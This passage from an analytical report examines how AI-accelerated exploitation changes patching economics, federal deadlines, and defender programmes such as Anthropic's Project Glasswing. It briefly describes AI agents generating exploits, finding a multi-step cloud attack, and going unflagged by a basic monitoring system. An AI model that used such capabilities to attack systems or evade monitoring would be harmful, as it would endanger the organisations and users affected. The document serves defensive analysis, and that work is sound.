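Gordon and Loeb also assume that attackers do not react to the defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds an attacker who invests to wear down the defender's controls, and finds that the defender should then spend more than Gordon and Loeb recommend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that when a system is very vulnerable, deterring the attacker completely may cost too much, but a smaller investment can lead the attacker to invest heavily. Taking the system offline may then be better than improving it a little.

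### What if both sides scale up?

Defenders can buy cheap AI labour too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe with asking in 2019 how the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity changes when both sides invest more. They argued that growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker and defender are equally likely to find any one of them, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed.

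| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |

Better tools leave defenders worse off until each side finds half the flaws, and better off after that. This pattern is a reasonable basis for Anthropic's prediction that defenders will "eventually" benefit more, but it depends on fixes reaching users at once and on nobody introducing new flaws, and neither is true.

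*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for flaws as a race in which the defender chooses its spending first and the attacker responds. In a race of this kind, a defender who finds flaws nine times as fast as the attacker loses 10 percent of the time. If the attacker becomes ten times faster, the defender loses 53 percent of the time, and can get back to 10 percent only by becoming ten times faster too. The model sets the rate of repair after a compromise separately, so a faster search by the attacker doesn't change it. Spending on removing intruders therefore keeps its value better than spending on finding flaws first, although a faster intruder may do more damage before the repair.

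### Choosing between urgency and redesign

All three models lead to the same test. The organisation recalculates the condition that a defence has to meet, using the new attacker's cost or speed, and checks whether it can meet that condition just by working faster or spending more on the same control. If it can, with enough margin to last until a redesign could be ready, urgency is the right response. If it cannot work that fast or spend that much, it has to change the design so that the condition no longer depends on the attacker's effort.

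Different organisations will get different answers to this test after the same jump. The wholesaler relied, without knowing it, on attacks costing too much to be worthwhile. A bank has always been worth a $10,000 attack, so it could never rely on that, and it probably already has barriers that hold against patient people. For the bank, the jump mostly means more attempts, and Lohn's formula suggests that a few extra layers can deal with those if the attackers are no better at beating each layer.

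The test can also lead to different decisions about different controls in the same company. The wholesaler's monitoring is worth speeding up as long as an intruder needs several hours to reach payroll. Its text-message login codes are friction, and staff can't make them harder to intercept, so it should replace them with hardware keys or passkeys. Patching could belong in either group, depending on how short the deadline can get before mistakes and outages do more harm than the attacks.

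Nobody at the wholesaler knows whether P is now six hours or 20 minutes. But staff can work out that the fastest response they could achieve would take about four hours, and that a separate payroll network is the only listed option that would protect payroll in either case.

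## How much faster can patching go, and what does haste cost?

The wholesaler with the WordPress shop plans to install patches within three days instead of 30, and under the newest official advice it would have only hours. Most organisations are much slower than either. CyberScoop reports that the 2026 edition of the annual data breach study by Verizon, an American telecoms company, covers patching at more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 those organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

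CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks, so few patches are more urgent than those for listed flaws. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study began with an exploited flaw, which made exploits the most common way in for the first time.

### Is there a speed limit?

Qualys, whose software scans customers' machines for flaws, contributed more than a billion patching records to Verizon's study. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes these records. If each flaw on each machine counts as one case, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of closing soon.

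Qualys's customers fix about two-thirds of their cases of known-exploited flaws within a month. In 2019 the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security estimated that a typical organisation could fix only about a tenth of all its open flaws in a month.

Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a case to closing it, much shorter than Verizon's 43. The two numbers probably measure different things. A company might patch most of its laptops in nine days but need another month to reach the last few servers and fix the flaw completely.

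Verizon suggests that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching. In the passage, quoted by the asset-inventory company runZero, organisations at their very best fix 30 to 40 percent of known-exploited cases in the first week. Abbasi, of Qualys, goes further and concludes that extra staff, tools or process cannot close the gap and that only automation, which Qualys sells, can.

His own figures do not clearly show a fixed limit on how much work defenders can do. Over four years the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Customers therefore closed about 38 million cases within 28 days at the start and about 343 million at the end, nine times as many. Some of the growth must come from CISA adding flaws to its list, and some may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but either way customers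 closed many more cases in the same time.

For a single flaw, people can also move much faster. On 26 August 2025, more than 28,000 Citrix NetScaler systems, which many companies use for remote access, had a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Three days later, Shadowserver (2025), a non-profit organisation that scans the internet, counted 12,400 that were still vulnerable. Some owners may have disconnected their systems instead of patching them, but more than half of the systems had been dealt with. The limit Verizon describes is better understood as a limit on responding this quickly to every flaw.

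### The new federal deadlines

In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and let many others wait. One reason it gave was AI's possible effect on how quickly flaws are exploited (CISA, 2026).

Agencies must check four things about each flaw: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether the exploit gives full control of the system rather than partial control. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check for intruders. Other combinations allow up to 60 days, and for the least urgent flaws an agency can wait until the system's next major upgrade, as Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains.

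At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The agency would patch a few flaws much faster and most more slowly. That is a sensible use of limited labour as long as attackers keep ignoring the flaws that can wait. If attackers ignored those flaws only because exploits took too long to write, the agency will need to reassess whether the 60 percent can still wait.

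Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that he expected three-day deadlines to be common and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. His predictions can't be tested yet, because agencies had 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules.

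The October flaws in PHP were an early test of faster patching. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported the deadline on 27 October. That Thursday was eight days after the patch and twelve days after Amazon's decoys caught the first attempt to exploit the flaws. Because the deadline ran from CISA's order, an agency could meet it and still patch too late.

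An agency can also take a system off the internet, which changes the answer to the first question and may extend the deadline. A company can copy that rule at no cost.

### When is the best moment to patch?

Before attackers became this fast, it was often right to wait before installing a patch. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) treated patching as a choice between two risks. A new patch may be faulty and break the system, but that risk falls as other people install the patch and report problems, while the risk of an attack rises. From the histories of published patches, the paper concluded that the best times to install one were 10 and 30 days after its release.

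A simplified version of the model shows what happens when attacks start earlier. If the wholesaler installs a patch on day t, its expected cost is

C(t) = F · 2^(−t/h) + a · max(0, t − s)

where F is the expected cost of a faulty patch on the day of release, h the number of days in which that risk halves, s the day attacks begin and a the expected loss for each day of exposure after that.

Suppose one patch in ten is faulty and the resulting outage costs $20,000. The expected outage loss, F, is then $2,000. Suppose also that the risk of a faulty patch halves every five days. Once attacks begin, the shop has a 1 percent chance each day of a break-in costing $60,000, so the expected daily loss, *a*, is $600. For an internal server, which is harder to reach, *a* is only $100.

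| Patch installed on | Shop, attacks from day 30 | Shop, attacks from day 1 | Internal server, attacks from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1,741 | $1,741 | $1,741 |
| Day 7 | $758 | $4,358 | $1,358 |
| Day 14 | $287 | $8,087 | $1,587 |
| Day 30 | $31 | $17,431 | $2,931 |

If attacks begin on day 30, the wholesaler should wait until then to patch, because other people will have found nearly all the patch's faults. If they begin on day 1, it should patch the shop that day but still wait about a week after release to patch the internal server. A single deadline for every machine would therefore be wrong for either the shop or the server.

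The lowest possible cost for the shop rises from $31 to $1,741 because the wholesaler now has to install patches that hardly anyone has tried. It can reduce that cost by making a faulty patch less harmful. If it can restore the old version within an hour and an outage costs only $2,000, patching on day 1 costs $174, and day 1 also becomes the best time to patch the internal server. A company that wants a shorter patching deadline should probably first buy good backups and a quick way to undo an update.

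The numbers are invented, and the model becomes less reliable as everyone speeds up, because waiting reveals faults only if somebody else patches first. If every company patches on day 1, none of them learns much from the others. Software makers can preserve some of the benefit of waiting by releasing an update to a small share of users and watching for failures before sending it to the rest.

### From patch to exploit

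The argument for patching on day 1 depends on attackers being able to turn a patch into an exploit quickly. In 2008 David Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could do this automatically in minutes, using patches for five Microsoft programs. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. Their tools compared the old and new versions of a program, found the added check and calculated an input that would fail it. That input triggered the flaw in unpatched copies.

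Not all of the five exploits gave control of the machine, and the method worked only when the fix was a check of this kind. Language models are not limited to such fixes. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40 known Linux flaws it selected, and the PaperCut attacker had a first victim four hours after downloading the patch.

Some flaws still take longer than a few hours to exploit after a patch is released. CrowdSec, which sells a web firewall, reported five days after the PHP patches that no public exploit worked reliably on a default installation. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in the second week that all the public exploits he knew of were broken, although two security companies, Calif and Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones that they had not released. The lack of working public exploits is only partly reassuring, because attackers don't always publish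 theirs. But a capable attacker who has the patch may still need more than a week to exploit a difficult flaw.

Brumley and colleagues also warned against giving out patches in stages, since anyone who gets one early can attack the people still waiting. The PHP maintainers took that risk when they spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October. Whittaker (2026) credits the early distribution with helping to prevent a wave of mass attacks in *PHP had a rough week for security*. He also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit, since some attackers had a head start anyway.

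Customers of those hosts were safe on the day of release without doing anything. A small company can get much of this speed by paying someone else to run its website.

### What speed buys against state-backed groups

*Software Updates Strategies* (Giorgio Di Tizio, Michele Armellini and Fabio Massacci, 2022) tested whether state-backed attackers depend on slow patching even though they can afford zero-days. The study collected 350 campaigns by 86 such groups from 2008 to 2020 and worked out which would have succeeded against companies with different update habits.

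Most of the campaigns used flaws that were already public. A company that waited a month to update had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised as one that updated instantly, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. This is strong evidence that speed helps, even against well-funded attackers. But a company that updated instantly would still have been compromised in 14 to 33 percent of attacks, and no patching deadline can reduce that further.

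Di Tizio and colleagues' main finding was that a company could skip most updates. If it installed only versions that fixed publicly known flaws, it made 12 percent of all possible updates and its odds of being compromised barely changed. Skipping the rest would free a lot of time for testing.

The advice may be out of date. Software makers often fix flaws without announcing them, and the 12 percent strategy skips those versions. Between 2008 and 2020, few attackers had time to search routine updates for unannounced fixes, but a cheap model can read all of them. The finding still supports CISA's approach of ranking updates, but a company that uses this approach should check the ranking often and avoid falling many versions behind.

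### The queue behind the deadline

Patches also have to wait for the people who install them. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a defender who discovers flaws at one rate and patches them in order at another. If new flaws arrive at rate γ and the team can patch at rate μ, the average time from joining the queue to a finished patch is

1 / (μ − γ)

If a team can install ten patches a month and receives eight, each patch will take half a month from arrival to installation. If the team receives nine and a half, each will take two months, even though nobody is working more slowly. This could explain part of Verizon's result, since the median organisation had about 50 percent more critical flaws to fix than in the previous year, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

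Cosandal and colleagues then add attackers to their model. While a flaw is open, each attacker who uses it draws in others, so the number of attackers grows at a net rate κ. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if κ is lower than both the discovery rate and the spare patching capacity, μ − γ.

| Case | Attack growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
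|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Patching twice as fast | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 5 |
| Patching ten times as fast | 0.15 | 0.25 | 9.20 | 4 |
| AI doubles both attack and defence | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |

Cosandal and colleagues report the rows for the baseline and for doubling both sides, and the other two follow from their formula. The first doubling of the patching rate is very effective, but even instant patching would leave four exploits per flaw, because attackers use flaws that the defender has not discovered. When AI doubles the rates on both sides, patching is more than fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than the defender finds flaws.

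The average is unbounded partly because the model assumes an endless supply of attackers, which lets a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time pull it up without limit. In a second version, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. The rates are also illustrative rather than drawn from data, so the result is a warning about a possible bottleneck, not a forecast.

For a company that only uses software, discovery mostly means finding which of its machines have the flaw, which many victims of Code Red could not do. CISA's order addresses this by requiring agencies to continuously list everything they expose to the internet. Cosandal and colleagues find that, for a fixed total budget, the discovery rate should equal the spare patching capacity. For many companies, that probably means spending the next dollar on an inventory.

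### Does urgency last?

People do patch quickly when a flaw makes the news. Heartbleed, disclosed on 7 April 2014, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted sites had the flaw at first. Two days later, 11 percent still had it.

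The share of sites still vulnerable levelled off after about two weeks. Almost two months after disclosure, 3 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Vulnerable sites also needed a new key and certificate, because an attacker might already have stolen the private key. Only 10 percent of the sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of the sites that did so kept the old key.

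Notifying operators sped up patching. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric's team began writing to the operators of some 150,000 unpatched machines, contacting half of them first. That half patched at a rate nearly 50 percent higher than the others. Some operators evidently didn't know they needed to patch or had forgotten, which is easier to fix than unwillingness.

Mandatory deadlines are meant to keep organisations patching quickly after news coverage fades. CISA reported in 2023 that the organisations it scans fixed flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities nine days sooner on average than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. Some of this difference would exist without deadlines, because organisations already prioritise flaws that are under attack.

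Abbasi's data are consistent with a modest, lasting effect. Patching of listed flaws improved from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024, then fell back to its 2023 level in 2025, while the number of cases grew by 78 percent. Most organisations in the data were under no legal deadline, so habit and better tools probably explain some of the improvement. Organisations seem to have maintained their urgency for several years, then faced more work than they could handle.

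### Outages

Faster patching increases the chance of breaking something, and several failures in November 2026 may be examples. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, lists failures within a week at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

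Only the NSA's outage has a known link to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems patched after the PHP alert did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. The outage came on 17 November, 27 days after the PHP patches, so it is poor evidence against a deadline of one or three days. The number of systems that needed patching at once may have been more of a problem than the speed.

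Delaying a patch does not protect against faults that appear only when something else changes. Microsoft traced part of its November outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The company did not say whether the fix was related to security. Under Beattie's model, in which waiting always exposes faults, Microsoft would have found the defect much earlier.

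The most expensive recent example of a hasty update came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once because it was meant to help the company's software recognise new attacks. It now releases such files in stages, so most customers receive them after a short delay.

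### Poisoned updates and lost evidence

Some developers have recently begun to delay updates, because updating promptly also lets in a malicious update sooner. Their programs rely on hundreds of small open-source packages, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version. William Woodruff examined ten such attacks in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) and found that in eight of them, the malicious version was discovered or removed in less than a week, so anyone who waited seven days before installing new versions would have avoided those eight.

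A seven-day wait would have been disastrous for a WordPress site in July, when attacks began within hours. But most new versions fix nothing urgent, so a company can wait a week before installing ordinary updates and skip the wait when a version fixes a published vulnerability. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, already works this way. The company should use an independent vulnerability database to decide which updates skip the wait, because an attacker could easily label a malicious version "urgent security fix". A week's wait would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed hidden for about nine months.

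Patching in a hurry can also destroy evidence. Traces of an intruder may exist only in a machine's memory, and restarting it to complete an update erases them. For the most urgent flaws, under CISA's guidance, agencies have two hours to identify which systems need attention and until the end of the first day to save the evidence and then apply the patch. By the third day they should have a report on whether anyone got in. Saving the evidence first delays the patch by some hours when speed matters most, but a company that patches first may never learn that an attacker had already created an account.

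### Tired people

People have to do all this work, often at night. In the second week of PHP2Shell, Sanabria ended his note by saying that he could really use a quieter week. He is one person, but a 2024 ISACA survey suggests his complaint is common: 66 percent of security professionals considered their job more stressful than five years before. The survey predates Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much stress the current patch wave has added.

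The people who write the patches are under pressure as well. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. CIS's essay says backlogs forced curl and the Internet Bug Bounty to close their programmes, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software. If maintainers rush out fixes to keep up, more patches will be faulty, and users will have more reason to wait before installing them.

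A company with one part-time administrator cannot realistically meet a permanent patching deadline of a few hours unless updates install themselves. It can manage an occasional emergency weekend, but with more than a thousand Microsoft fixes a month, the emergency has no obvious end. The wholesaler would do better to let the shop update automatically, keep a tested backup, and call the administrator only when an update fails.

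### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

Some systems will miss any patching deadline because no patch exists for them. The PHP maintainers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 but offer no official fix for 8.1 or older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Some Linux distributors repair old versions themselves, but many site owners will have to upgrade, which can break their websites. An earlier Censys survey, *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, found outdated PHP on over 70 percent of the WordPress sites it could see. Outdated copies of Microsoft's web server, IIS, are also still in use. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reports that about 227,000 of the 511,000 were too old even for the extended updates that Microsoft sells.

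Hospital staff can't always install an available patch themselves because, as WannaCry showed, only the manufacturer can update some scanners. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually doesn't need to approve a change that only improves security, but the manufacturer has to check that the device still treats patients correctly.

In January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about a backdoor in the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor, which had no patch. The FDA told hospitals to unplug the monitor's network cable and switch off its wireless connection, or to stop using it if staff relied on it to watch patients remotely. Disconnecting the monitor took a minute, but the hospital then needed a nurse nearby or a different monitor to watch the patient.

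Factories and power stations cannot easily stop their machines to install available patches. A refinery may run for several years between planned shutdowns, and restarting a controller at the wrong moment can damage equipment or injure someone. In Beattie's terms, a faulty patch could do so much harm that the best time to patch may be the next planned shutdown, even if attacks begin on the first day. Until then, the operator has to reduce the daily risk, usually by separating the control network from the office network and restricting who can connect to it.

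A filter in front of the system can also give some protection until it is patched. CrowdSec says its rule against the PHP attacks was active 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, and blocked requests from 17 addresses before the flaws were public. These are the vendor's figures for its own product, and wp2shell showed how easily attackers can get around a hurried rule. Still, for a site stuck on PHP 8.1, such a rule may be the best protection available this week.

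Sanabria points out that PHP is also built into old routers, storage devices and management consoles. He considers these low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them, and recommends patching public websites first. That order is right for a company with little time, but attacks can also spread through trusted networks, as NotPetya did. The wholesaler may well have a forgotten storage device that runs PHP. If its maker no longer issues updates, the company can block access to it from the internet today, put it on a separate network from payroll this month and replace it when it has the money.

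## Does giving defenders the same AI tools offset the jump?

A company can install a patch only after somebody has found the flaw and written the fix. Software makers now use AI for this work too, and Anthropic gave some of them early access to Mythos Preview. They have found many more flaws as a result, but it is less clear whether attackers now have fewer to exploit.

### Project Glasswing

The early-access programme for Mythos Preview began on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received the model. They could use it only for defence, on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security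 organisations. It did not plan to put the model on general sale.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

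Smaller organisations had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could have a newer model scan their own code. SecurityWeek reports that customers receive the findings and suggested fixes but cannot use the model directly, and a person has to approve each fix.

In October, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals in three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's ordinary models block most cyber work, and the higher tiers block less. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, but testers who break into systems need a tier that only organisations can join, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in return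 for fewer filters.

Two days after that expansion, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Did the partners find more flaws?

The best independent evidence comes from Queen Mary University of London. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of them could join at any point. The model behind the comparison is

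log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it had Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect for anything that changed for everybody. Mosk puts β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. For a firm that used to disclose 29 flaws a month, that means about 36 more.

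The estimate depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Months after launch | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | April to September | 120 percent |
| Chinese and Russian firms | April to September | 120 percent |
| 26 large firms from other countries | April and May | 40 percent |
| Chinese firms, with Claude Opus 4.6 counted separately | April to September | 60 percent |

The Russian firms make no difference because they had only ten recorded flaws in the period. The comparison with large firms elsewhere stops in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest in those first two months, at roughly 30 and 70 percent, so the short period explains much of the lower figure.

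The last row may not reflect Mythos Preview alone, because Chinese firms could not use Opus 4.6 either, and it had been on general sale since February. When Mosk separates the two models, the Glasswing firms show a rise of nearly 60 percent from February and a further rise of about 60 percent from April. The February figure probably overstates the effect of Opus 4.6, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Even so, some of the gain may have come from Opus 4.6, which most companies could buy.

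Oracle was not a launch partner, but its disclosures rose from about 28 a month to 719 after June. It may have joined in the expansion, whose members Anthropic did not name, or used something else.

The additional flaws included serious ones, as the number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those a test can confirm. The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

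There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they are much larger than the Chinese ones. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the Chinese group's flaws. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. If the authorities had tightened those rules in April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk checked for this and found that Chinese disclosures had risen slightly.

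### Could they fix what they found?

Finding twice as many flaws could have overwhelmed the people who repair them. To check, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms fixed these reported flaws no more slowly after April than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

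These records cover only flaws that vendors have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers about 50 organisations and the second covers 13, but the difference is large enough to suggest a backlog of undisclosed flaws.

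### Where did the outside researchers go?

Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software. They had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with vendors that did. Researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they do not seem to have given up.

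This is good news for companies whose suppliers are outside the programme, though the numbers are small. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the fall is about one report every two years. Part of the fall may continue a decline that began in 2025.

Mosk argues that the vendors' own AI searches drove these researchers away. But outsiders' reports to Glasswing firms roughly tripled over the same period, and most of the increase came from people with no recorded finds in 2024. These newcomers may have driven established researchers away as much as the vendors' searches did.

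### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, which seems like a large drop in attacks.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if they exploit as many as before. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. If disclosures rise by 120 percent to 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6 percent. That drop of 0.8 points is nearly all of the fall that Mosk measured.

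Mosk interprets the result the same way and calls it dilution. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack, while a model that reads code mostly finds flaws that nobody is attacking. Adding thousands of these unattacked flaws almost automatically lowers the share of known flaws that are exploited.

The number of exploited flaws is the better measure, and it did not change significantly. But such flaws are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. Going by Mosk's standard errors, the number exploited within three months could have fallen by two-thirds or risen by almost 40 percent, and the number exploited within one month could have more than doubled. The comparison also includes only flaws published by the end of May, before the attacks on PaperCut and PHP.

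An early benefit would have been hard to see because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. Any reduction should appear later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one documented case of the effect. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers knew of, and the developers patched it before anyone used it.

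The disclosures did not lead to an obvious wave of attacks, even though public exploit code for Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. If so, the extra exploit code could become more dangerous as AI gives attackers more capacity.

Above all, Mosk has data on when vendors release fixes but not on when users install them. More disclosures mean more patches to install, and many organisations were already falling behind. Until they install a patch, its release may leave them worse off, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

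### Trials on defenders' own systems

The UK government tried frontier models on its own public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions with teams from nine government organisations. The sessions produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries.

One finding involved the machine that automatically processed code changes for an important digital service. The service had protections against changes proposed by strangers, but commenting on a proposed change did not trigger them, so anyone could run their own code on the machine by posting a specially worded comment, and perhaps steal the passwords stored there.

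The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that attackers had used any of the 407 weaknesses. Some were already known and covered by other protections, so the total overstates how many were dangerous. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. It chose public code partly because sharing it with AI companies needed little extra review. NHS England gave up that convenience when it made its code private.

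*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods that the AI Security Institute tested over two weeks on a copy of its own research platform, which runs in a commercial cloud. Engineers asked a model to read the source code, let an agent attack the platform by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model step by step.

Reading the code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. It produced the most "critical" and "high" warnings, many exaggerated, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. The other two methods both found a real and unexpected five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. One model found this attack for less than £150, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000 in model usage.

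The exercise also tested monitoring by accident. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected the repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The wholesaler with the WordPress shop should ask its monitoring service which kind of system it uses.

Both organisations were describing their own successes and had specialists available, but their accounts show that almost anyone can now afford to search for flaws. AISI found that every model it used identified something worth fixing, so a defender can begin without the most restricted model. Most of the cost is staff, as the firms that answered the FCA also found.

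### AI defenders against AI attackers

Neither trial had an opponent, whereas in an attack-and-defence contest each team protects a vulnerable machine while trying to break into its rival's. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) cites such contests as evidence that AI defenders patch flaws faster than AI attackers exploit them. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops defensive agents.

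In the 2025 study behind this claim, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran agents in 23 contests. Defenders patched successfully 54.3 percent of the time, while attackers gained initial access 28.3 percent of the time. But some patches stopped the service from working. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent when a patch counted only if the service stayed available, and to 15.2 percent when the defender also had to keep out every intruder. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

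The stricter rules are closer to what a business needs. If an agent secures the wholesaler's shop but breaks the checkout, the shop loses sales just as it would in an attack. But the contests used older models, and patching a machine is not the exact opposite of breaking into one, so the percentages are a poor guide to who would win today.

### What happens to the maintainers?

A company like Microsoft can assign more staff to a flood of reports. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows how far its search of more than 1,000 such projects had got:

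| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive reports straight away.)

The last number was bound to be low, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days and many reports were only weeks old. It may also have missed fixes that projects released without an announcement. But Anthropic accepts that the low number also reflects a real problem. Maintainers were already dealing with a stream of worthless AI-written bug reports, and several said they had no spare capacity. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

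Cloud Security Alliance figures, which also come from Anthropic, cover flaws of every severity. By the same date, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects, almost six per project, and maintainers had patched 97 of the reported flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who handled six of them one after another would need twelve weeks, nearly all of the 90 days. That average only includes flaws already patched, so the harder ones will probably take longer.

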